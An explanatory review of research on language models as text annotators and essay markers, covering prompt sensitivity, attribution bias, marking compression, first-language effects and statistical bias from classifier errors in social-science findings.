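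There is little direct evidence about how preference training affects a model's labels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, compared two versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, on five datasets of sentiment and offensive language. The base version was 7 percentage points more accurate than the instruction-tuned version, but its labels depended much more on whether the labelled examples in the prompt came before or after the text to be classified. Instruction tuning involves more than training on preferences, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of preference training.

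Bias in reward models may have causes other than the raters' opinions. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) cites a finding by Fulay and colleagues that some reward models favour left-leaning statements even when trained on verified facts instead of human preferences. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models can also penalise a dialect.

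### The codebook and the form of the question

Some differences between codebooks are deliberate. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech and broke them into 14 elements. For example, some definitions mention irony and coded language, and some exclude attacks on a person's opinions. Each choice changes which posts count as hateful, whether a person or a model labels them.

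A more detailed definition doesn't affect every model in the same way. Melis and colleagues combined the elements into new definitions, keeping the wording of each element constant, and tested them on three fairly small models and three datasets. The extra detail sometimes reduced the number of hateful posts a model missed, and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms.

Some rewordings of a prompt change labels much more than others, even when they all keep its meaning. When Camuffo and colleagues rearranged the clauses of a prompt, the results differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those of other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

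Even with fixed definitions, the way a question is asked affects the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under twelve task designs. The designs asked about the two categories together or separately, presented tweets singly or in groups of six, and either asked for a confidence score or did not. All of these are reasonable choices, yet the share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Three runs of the same combination usually gave similar results.

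Grouping the tweets lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3. There is no simple correction, because grouping raised the share labelled hateful in three models and lowered it in four. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of this size is about 1.7 points either way, but it rose to 17.7 points when Reiter and colleagues also counted the choice of model and design as sources of error.

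People's answers also depend on task design. Across five versions of a questionnaire about the same tweets, the shares varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 to 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 to 5.7 points across the models' task designs. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire versions didn't match the models' twelve designs. Part of the difference may be that people react differently to a change of format, so their reactions partly cancel out, whereas one model may react in much the same way on thousands of tweets.

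### The order and names of the answers

A language model represents each word together with its position in the prompt. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) explains that the order of the labels can therefore affect which one the model chooses. For example, "negative, neutral, positive" and "positive, neutral, negative" offer the same answers but are different inputs.

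Wang and colleagues had language models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1, "very negative", to 5, "very positive". They reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant "very positive", and made the same change in the 25 labelled examples in the prompt. After they converted the answers back to the original scale, between 8.5% and 19.5% of labels had changed, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's labels changed least, and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick changed most.

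Some of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its labels when given the same prompt twice and 10% when the scale was reversed. In four of the ten models, reversing the scale had no clear effect beyond this variation. Wang and colleagues argue that the first test avoids this problem because the models always chose their most probable answer, but models don't always give the same labels even at temperature zero.

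Changes in a model's labels may go equally in both directions, in which case they don't show bias. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured the direction in a 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked it which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a third set. They used 180 groups of three sets and 32 versions of the prompt for each group, balancing the order and names of the options so that an unbiased model would choose the first option half the time. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and chose "B" over "C" 74% of the time. When the sets were in alphabetical order and the question asked for the closer one without an explanation, it chose "B" 92% of the time.

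Brucks and Toubia suggest that models favour "B" because it is more common than "C" in their training text. Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed the preference for a name, but the models then chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54%. In a further experiment, telling the model that the order and names were random didn't help.

Averaging over every version of the prompt did work. Suppose a model prefers "negative" over "neutral" with strength $d$, and listing a label first adds $a$ to the preference for it. The total preference for "negative" is $d + a$ when it comes first and $d - a$ when it comes second, so the average is $d$. But if $a$ is larger than $d$, the model picks whichever label comes first. If the researcher sees only the chosen labels, the two runs produce a tie, so averaging removes the bias but doesn't reveal the right label.

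### Information about the author

A post often comes with a username, location or short biography. Germani and Spitale tested how much such details affect a model's judgment of a text. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 contentious topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt gave no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

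When no author was given, average agreement was generally above 90%. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for statements about international politics, where it was 24.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". It explained the 0% rating by saying that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have judged whether the opinion suited the author instead of whether it was well argued.

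General hostility to China wouldn't explain every result. Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American, and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was Chinese. Germani and Spitale chose the individual cases as illustrations, so the averages are better evidence of the usual effect. The researchers suggest the associations could come from the training text or from tuning, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

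This mistake is also easier to make when rating agreement than when labelling sentiment. Still, the effect resembles that of party names, and the same remedy applies unless the details change what the words mean, as a dialect can.

### A test in Bangla

Models are trained on much less text in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, than in English, so their training data contains fewer examples of Bangla insults and political references. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Half of the comments were harmless, and three graduate students had voted on which of six labels to give each comment. The models were prompted to label as an annotator with a particular identity, such as "Female", and then as one without it, "Not Female". The mismatch rate measures how much the labels differed between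 the two.

| Model | Parameters | Mismatch rate | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 3.2% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 2.8% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3.2% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 8 billion | 2.7% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 70 billion | 2.5% | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 3.5% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not published | 6.8% | 0.65 |
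| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not published | 22.0% | 0.21 |

The figures are averages over eleven identities. Larger models were not reliably more stable or less biased by this measure. The larger DeepSeek model agreed with the human labels much better than the smaller one did, but its mismatch rate was almost the same. Stability also did not guarantee quality, since the smallest Llama model rarely changed its labels but agreed with the human ones hardly more than chance.

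The identities described the annotator, not the author of the comment. People from different groups label some posts differently, so a model that changes its label when told to act as a woman may be following the instruction. Some changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The experiment had no matching test in English, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the language. It also used models older than those of late 2026.

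### One model in place of a hundred moderators

Suppose 100 moderators review posts in twenty styles of writing, all equally common. Each moderator misreads one style and wrongly removes every harmless post in it, along with 5% of other harmless posts. Five moderators misread each style. If posts go to moderators at random, the chance that a harmless post disappears is

$$0.05 \times 100\% + 0.95 \times 5\% = 9.75\%$$

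whatever its style.

The company then replaces them all with one model, which completely misreads one style but wrongly removes only 1% of harmless posts in the other styles.

| Harmless posts wrongly removed | Authors using the style the model misreads | Other authors | All authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 moderators | 9.75% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| One model | 100% | 1% | 5.95% |

Replacing human moderators with the model cuts the average error by more than a third and leaves 95% of authors much better off, but the other 5% have every post wrongly removed. Under the old system, these authors could appeal to a second moderator, who would probably decide correctly about nine times in ten. Running the model again would give the same answer, and if other platforms use the same model, moving to one of them wouldn't help.

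Using several models restores some of the variety, but less than one would expect from their number, because different models often make the same mistakes. The results also depend heavily on which model is used. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hateful on average, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the same tweets hateful.

A model's errors can spread to other classifiers if developers train them on its labels. For each of 14 tasks from published studies, Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, trained BERT separately on 1,000 labels from GPT-4 and on 1,000 human labels. The table gives medians across the tasks. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belonged to the category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flagged, both judged against human labels.

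| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The two versions of BERT had similar overall scores, but the one trained on GPT-4's labels flagged too many texts, as GPT-4 did, while the one trained on human labels missed more. Pangakis and Wolken warn that a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels would magnify GPT-4's biases, and suggest recruiting human annotators from varied backgrounds to make shared errors less likely.

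A varied group of annotators helps only if the final label reflects their differences. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation fails to capture how attitudes towards reclaimed slurs vary within communities. A majority vote among human moderators would hide much of that variation too.

### Testing and changing the instructions

The best argument for language-model annotators is that researchers can experiment on them freely. A person who has read a post with its author's nationality can't then judge it without that knowledge. Each coder in the Austrian experiment therefore saw only one version of a statement, while the language models could label every version.

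Germani and Spitale, writing on the German science news service idw, advise users to run the same question with and without the source and to treat a changed answer as a likely sign of bias. Such tests are cheap. Pangakis and Wolken labelled more than 75,000 texts with GPT-4 for under $500.

Some tests don't need human labels. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes four, which check whether a model uses only the permitted labels, matches a definition copied from the codebook to its label, labels the codebook's own examples correctly, and gives the same answers when the categories appear in a different order. All four models it tested were sensitive to the order. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes another check, replacing meaningful label names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1" to see whether the model relies on the names.

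Researchers can then revise the instructions. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) treats this like training a new human annotator. The model labels some texts, and the researchers compare its labels with the correct ones and rewrite the instructions to address the differences. The model can then apply the new instructions to the whole collection at once, whereas human moderators would each need retraining and might interpret the new rule differently.

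But a researcher can't necessarily tell from the instructions which rule the model applies, as the experiment with swapped definitions showed. Rewriting the instructions may not help much either. Pangakis and Wolken repeated 27 tasks with GPT-4, and precision or recall was below 0.5 in nine of them. Revising the prompts improved the results only slightly. Mishra and colleagues had more success adding examples labelled according to the swapped definitions, which made models follow the new definitions much more often.

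A model's explanations are not a dependable check on its labels. In the Bangla experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations scored about 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to those written by people, although its labels agreed poorly with the human ones. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores tend to be high for most explanations.

Altering the text is a better test, but it can reveal a bias only if someone thinks to alter the right detail. The company with one moderation model could discover which style the model misreads by testing a few dozen harmless posts in that style. But it would need someone who recognised the style and knew the posts were harmless, and it may have just dismissed the moderators who could do that.

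## Automated marking of essays

An essay mark is a label on a long scale, usually out of 100, and a single point can separate a pass from a fail. Markers weigh argument, evidence and style, so they have more room to disagree than people who sort reviews into positive and negative. Attempts to automate marking nevertheless date back to the 1960s, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026).

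### From measured features to written rubrics

The earliest systems that Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, describe, such as Project Essay Grade, predicted human marks from features that a program can measure. Developers collect essays that people have already marked, measure features such as length and spelling errors, and give each feature the weight that brings the predictions closest to the human marks. An invented example is

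$$\text{mark} = 30 + 0.02\,w + 40\,v - 1.5\,e$$

where $w$ is the number of words, $v$ is the number of different words divided by $w$, and $e$ is the number of errors per 100 words. An essay of 1,000 words with $v$ = 0.45 and $e$ = 2 gets 30 + 20 + 18 − 3 = 65. If the student adds 200 words that repeat the argument, $v$ might fall to 0.42, but the mark still rises to 67.8. The formula has no term for whether the argument is right. It works only because people who argue well also tend to write at length and make few errors.

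Later systems learned their own features from marked essays. A language model can instead mark from a prompt that contains the question, the essay and a rubric, which describes the standard for each mark. Some developers train the model further on marked essays.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, compares feature-based systems with general-purpose language models. Experts can see how a feature-based system arrived at a mark, but the system can learn bias from the human marks it is trained on. A general-purpose language model's marks are hard to explain. Williamson lists the model's training data as a source of bias, but not human marking, though human marks can also introduce bias if the prompt includes marked examples. Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates.

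### 761 psychology essays

*AI in University Assessment* (2026), from OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduce university marks. For the study, 125 students at three British universities volunteered 761 psychology essays, which staff had marked in the normal way between 2022 and 2025. The models then marked each essay out of 100.

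The team wrote 27 prompts by combining three levels of detail in the rubric, three kinds of guidance about the usual spread of marks, and three ways of arriving at a mark. They picked the best prompt for each model on 153 of the essays and then used it on all 761, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

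The models' marks were highly repeatable. When they marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed closely with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91. All three chose the same degree band (first, upper second, lower second, third or fail) for only 56% of essays, but at least two chose the same band for more than 99%.

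Agreement with the human marks was much lower. One of OpRaise's measures is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that one marker scores $i$ and the other scores $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. A gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

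| Combined system against human marks | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the researchers suspect that the range of grades caused the differences. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote every essay in an exam hall, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where every essay was coursework. A narrow range makes it easier to hit the right band with a middling mark. But it normally lowers rank correlation, because fewer essays are clearly better or worse than others. Cambridge also had the highest rank correlation, so the range of grades can't be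 the whole explanation. Exam essays may be easier to mark than coursework, or Cambridge's human marks may be more consistent.

OpRaise found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had a wider vocabulary, used more complex sentences or linked their ideas more explicitly. These effects were small, and vocabulary was the strongest predictor of the combined marks. Human marks were barely related to any of these features.

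The models also compressed the range of marks. On average, every model gave several points less to an essay that a person had marked 75, and several points more to one marked 50. The spread of a model's marks, divided by the spread of the human marks, ran from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Some of the prompts told the models to correct for this tendency, but it remained.

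### How a perfect marker would look

Some of this compression would appear even if the machine made no mistakes. Suppose that the correct marks for a set of essays average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and that each human mark adds a random error with a standard deviation of 6. The human marks then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2 + 6^2}$ = 10. An essay that a person marked 75 is probably good, but the marker probably also erred on the generous side. If the marks follow a bell curve, its correct mark is on average

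$$60 + \frac{8^2}{8^2 + 6^2}\,(75 - 60) = 69.6$$

A perfect marker would therefore seem to under-mark such essays by 5.4 points and over-mark those with a human mark of 50 by 3.6 points. Its spread ratio would be 8/10 = 0.8. The table compares it with two other markers, using the usual British band boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70.

| Compared with one human's marks | Average for essays the human marked 75 | Spread ratio | Same degree band | Average gap |
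|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect marker | 69.6 | 0.8 | 56% | 4.8 |
| Second human, equally noisy | 69.6 | 1.0 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Marker who gives every essay 60 | 60 | 0 | 34% | 8.0 |

The lower marks for essays at 75 and the higher marks for essays at 50 are therefore weak evidence of bias, because a perfect marker or a second human would also produce them. The band accuracy at Cambridge and Nottingham also looks less poor compared with the 56% that a perfect marker would achieve. The 35% at Manchester Metropolitan is harder to explain this way, unless the human marks there were much noisier than in the example.

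The published correlations limit how noisy OpRaise's human marks could have been. A perfect marker's correlation with the human marks equals its spread ratio, which is 0.8 in the invented example. A machine's correlation can't be higher than that if its errors are unrelated to the human markers' random errors. At Cambridge, the combined system reached a rank correlation of 0.65, so a perfect marker's spread ratio there would be at least about 0.65. Gemini's ratio of 0.47 is well below this, so noise in the human marks can't fully explain its compression. Noise could explain all of the compression behind Claude's ratio of 0.82 at Nottingham.

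Caution is another possible cause. A marker who is unsure about an essay makes smaller errors on average by staying near the middle. For marks that correlate at $r$ with the human marks, the spread ratio that minimises the squared error is also $r$. A cautious marker with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore spread its marks half as widely as the human markers do. Nobody has shown that language models compress marks for this reason, but the mathematical result does mean that a wider spread wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate. Such caution disadvantages the students with the best essays by lowering their marks.

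Random error in the human marks is a poor explanation for the models' preference for varied vocabulary. Such error would reduce the correlation between vocabulary and marks from, say, 0.25 for a perfect marker to 0.20 for a human, but would not nearly eliminate it. The models seem to have rewarded something that the human markers mostly ignored.

### How consistent human markers are

OpRaise had only one final mark for each essay, so it couldn't measure how consistent the human markers were, but evidence from other exams suggests that markers' random error is large. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three members of staff marked the same handwritten answers, and the weighted kappa between pairs of them was only 0.50 to 0.59. The best automated systems reached about 0.73 with the course examiner. These systems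 had extra training, presumably on that examiner's marks, so they may have learned one person's habits as well as the marking standard.

The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* (2026) covers research on the exams that English pupils take at 16. The research suggests that many thousands of pupils who failed could have passed if senior examiners had marked their papers.

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favour of machine marking. The study comes from a company, Medly AI, which tested models on its own mock exams. Two examiners marked each of 899 English answers, and the weighted kappa between their marks was 0.65. GPT-5.5's weighted kappa with the two examiners averaged 0.75.

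Agreeing with examiners more than they agree with each other is easier than it sounds, because a comparison between two examiners includes the random errors of both. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and two examiners agree at 0.65, a perfect marker would agree with each of them at $\sqrt{0.65}$, or about 0.81. GPT-5.5 scored below that but still agreed with examiners more than a second examiner did. The English test had only eight questions, and an independent exam board would be a better source for this claim.

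Baumartz and colleagues provide independent support. They had 15 models score 631 German answers about economics and medicine, which two to five people had already scored. Replacing one person with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. However, they tried 523 prompt configurations, and choosing the best of so many tends to make the result look better than it is. The answers were also responses to defined tasks with detailed criteria, so they were probably easier to mark than a psychology essay.

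### Generous in Cardiff, harsh in Durham

Two further studies from 2026 found errors in opposite directions. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues at Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 first-year bioscience essays. A single academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and the marks averaged 66.1. The models marked the essays under four conditions.

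| What the model received | GPT-4o, compared with the human average | GPT-5.1 Instant, compared with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and essay | +1.2 (not significant) | −3.6 |
| Rubric, with all the essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| The same, plus human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| The same, plus human marks and feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

Kay and colleagues also found strong compression. The models marked essays about 16 points higher than humans did when the human mark was 50, and about 13 points lower when it was 80. Across the criteria, each extra human point raised the predicted machine mark by only 0.038 points. The figure for the perfect marker in the earlier example was 0.64, so noise could produce so small an increase only if the human marks were almost entirely random. Kay and colleagues suggest that the rubric may be partly responsible, because models may struggle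 to distinguish words like "excellent" and "outstanding".

How the team chose the essays also affects the spread ratio. They picked essays with low, medium and high marks from a set of 450, and an extreme mark is more likely to contain a large error. In the earlier example, choosing essays this way might raise the standard deviation of the human marks from 10 to 14. A perfect marker's spread ratio would then fall from 0.8 to 0.73.

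In the Durham study *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark short essays on the history and philosophy of physics. Each of the 55 scripts contained five essays of about 300 words. The models were far too harsh, averaging 52.4 without guidance and 53.6 with the guidance that the human markers had used, while the human marks averaged 66.3.

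The models probably marked harshly because the prompt told them to "be strict about what earns credit". Yeadon and colleagues didn't test a version without this instruction, so its effect is uncertain. With identical instructions, the average error without guidance also varied by model, from 9.6 points for Grok 4.1 to 25.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Fox and colleagues also found that some models marked English essays more harshly than other models did.

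The Durham team then added five marked examples to the prompt. The models' average mark rose to 64.0, and the standard deviation of their marks fell from 11.0 to 4.3, below the 6.1 of the human marks. The examples probably caused the narrower spread because their average human marks ran only from 61 to 71 out of 100, though they ranged from weak to strong by Durham's standards. The models had learned where marks usually fall but ranked the essays no better. The rank correlation between their average mark and the human average was 0.03 with the examples and 0.09 without any guidance.

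These results suggest that how generously or harshly language models mark on average depends heavily on the model, the instructions and any examples. With Cardiff's prompts, the models marked generously when they saw many essays in one chat, and the researchers couldn't explain why. OpRaise chose its prompts by how closely the resulting marks agreed with human marks, and its models' average errors switched between too generous and too harsh in the upper 50s or low 60s, near the middle of the range.

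### Explicit criteria

Yeadon and colleagues also tested tasks with clearer right answers, and the models ranked those much better.

| Durham task | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the official solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| School and textbook questions, without a solution | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| University exam questions, without a solution | 0.61 to 0.69 |
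| Scientific plots, on a described scale from 0 to 5 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays, without guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Researchers conclude that machine marking works best when the criteria refer to features a marker can observe. But a model may follow explicit criteria even when they are wrong. When the researchers gave models false solutions to school and textbook questions, the average error of the models' combined mark was 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% when they gave no solution.

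The comparison between tasks doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. Older language models wrote all the answers to the structured questions, and many were plainly right or wrong. The essays may have been nearly equal in quality, which would make them hard to rank under any rubric. Five people marked every essay script, and the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was only 0.054.

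Averaging the five markers helps, but the reference remains poor. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, it is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.054}{1 + 4 \times 0.054} = 0.22$$

Even a perfect marker would then have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.22}$ = 0.47 with the human average. With 55 scripts, this ceiling is very uncertain. The essay results therefore show that models can match the usual level of marks without matching the human ranking, but they are weak evidence of whether models can recognise a good essay.

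Repeatability also depended on the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same mark in all five runs to about nine in ten of the school and textbook questions. But every essay script's total varied across six runs, even at temperature zero, typically by about 3 points. OpRaise's models were much steadier on long essays, so a university can't assume that the model it chooses will be as repeatable as those.

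### First language and ethnicity

Students who write in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary or organise an essay differently, and a marker that rewards style could put them at a disadvantage. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested this on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad. The essays included 1,100 for each of eleven first languages. Trained raters had scored them from 1 to 5, but the public data include only a low, medium or high band.

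Gayed used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, with extra training on 480 essays about other topics. It chose the same band as human markers 78% of the time. Within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The average gap was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones. Of the essays that people had placed in the low band, the model placed 52% of those by the European group in a higher band, but only 34% of those by the East Asian group.

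Gayed suggests that the model may favour European habits of writing, or that the broad bands may hide real differences in quality. The medium band covers scores of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. If one group's essays in this band split 20%, 30% and 50% between those scores, and another group's split 50%, 30% and 20%, their averages are 3.15 and 2.85. An unbiased marker would then produce a gap of 0.30, about as large as the observed one.

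Gayed's figures make this explanation more plausible. German speakers had the largest share of essays in the high band, at 61%, and the model also scored them highest relative to others in the same band. Japanese speakers had the smallest share, at 17%, and tied with Korean speakers for the lowest relative scores. Across all eleven languages, the rank correlation between high-band share and relative score is 0.96. Hindi speakers, who are not in the European group, came second in human marks and third in the model's relative scores. A group with many high marks probably has more essays near the top of each band, and more good essays that a human rater marked too low.

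The pattern doesn't rule out bias, since a model that preferred the style of the stronger groups would produce a similar one. The original half-point scores would help to separate the explanations, but they are not public. But Gayed found that the number of training essays from each language did not predict the gaps. Chinese speakers wrote the most training essays, yet the model scored them below average for their bands.

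Systems built without language models can have this problem too. Baumartz and colleagues cite one that gave lower ratings to pupils who were still learning English.

There is much less evidence on ethnicity. Williamson notes that studies have found AI marking performs differently across demographic groups, and treats fairness checks as essential. OpRaise warns that AI marking may affect some groups more than others, but its published results compare universities, not ethnic groups. Removing names from essays wouldn't rule out ethnic bias, because a writer's dialect or first language can still show in the text.

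## Human checks and statistical corrections

If a classifier makes more mistakes on one group's texts than on another's, a study that relies on its labels can find a difference between the groups where none exists. Researchers can correct such a result with a random sample of human labels, though the correction depends on how accurate those labels are.

### How unequal errors become a false finding

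Suppose a company compares customer reviews from the north and the south of a country. It has 10,000 reviews from each region, and in both regions 30% of them are negative. Its classifier finds 90% of the negative reviews in each region. But it wrongly flags 5% of the other southern reviews and 15% of the other northern ones, perhaps because it mistakes a northern turn of phrase for anger. The share it reports as negative is

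$$p = ts + f(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the true share, $t$ is the share of negative reviews that it finds and $f$ is the share of other reviews that it wrongly flags. This gives 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5% for the south and 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 37.5% for the north. The company sees a gap of 7 points that doesn't exist.

A significance test offers no protection. It usually requires a gap of about two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error.

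| Reviews per region | Reported gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points | 6.7 points | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 7 points | 2.1 points | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 7 points | 0.67 points | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 points | 0.067 points | 105 |

Collecting more reviews only makes the company more confident in a false result. An ordinary accuracy check wouldn't worry the company much, because the classifier labels 90% of all the reviews correctly.

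Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. If 20% of the northern reviews and 30% of the southern ones were negative, the classifier would report 30% for the north and 30.5% for the south, almost erasing the ten-point gap. Equal error rates are less dangerous in a comparison this simple. If $t$ were 0.90 and $f$ were 0.05 in both regions, the classifier would shrink any real gap to 85% of its size but would not create a false one.

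Classification errors can also produce a relationship that doesn't appear with human labels. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, say that many researchers wrongly assume errors always weaken a result. They give an example with 448,000 comments from news sites. Google's Perspective classifier matched the human annotators' labels on 92% of the comments, but it wrongly labelled comments toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. The researchers then ran a regression to test whether toxic comments got fewer likes. They found a small negative relationship with Perspective's labels and none with the human labels.

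Few researchers had allowed for this problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Most (85%) reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% said explicitly that the classifier had mislabelled some texts, and one used a statistical correction.

### Wrong conclusions in 37 tasks

Language models make the problem harder to control because a researcher can produce a new classifier just by rewording a prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing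 economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from human labels.

| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
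| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to the hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. For GPT-4o, it is the average of 26% and 36%.

Purely random labels hide nearly every real difference but rarely create a false one. GPT-4o created false differences three times as often as the random labels did, as one would expect if its errors were more common in some groups of texts than in others.

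Some of these "wrong" conclusions may be harmless. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the machine's give 0.04, the results are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Baumann and colleagues found error rates of up to about 70% close to the threshold, but the rates stayed high well away from it. The estimated effect sizes were also unreliable. When GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate was within 10% of the human one in only 2.7% of cases.

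High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time, and on another, a model with an F1 of 0.93 did so 50% of the time. Across tasks, the risk ranged from 5% for spotting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false finding by picking the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, this was still true of 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance, register the choice publicly and report the results of every combination they registered.

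The experiment treats the human labels as correct. To make this more reasonable, the team removed texts on which annotators had disagreed, so the risk on unclear texts could be higher or lower than the experiment found. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by a keyword and might not interest anyone. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and the larger models did better, although the gains were small beyond about 30 billion parameters.

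Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how risky it was to automate. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models and people tend to disagree on the same texts, which would suggest that tasks with high human agreement are safer to automate.

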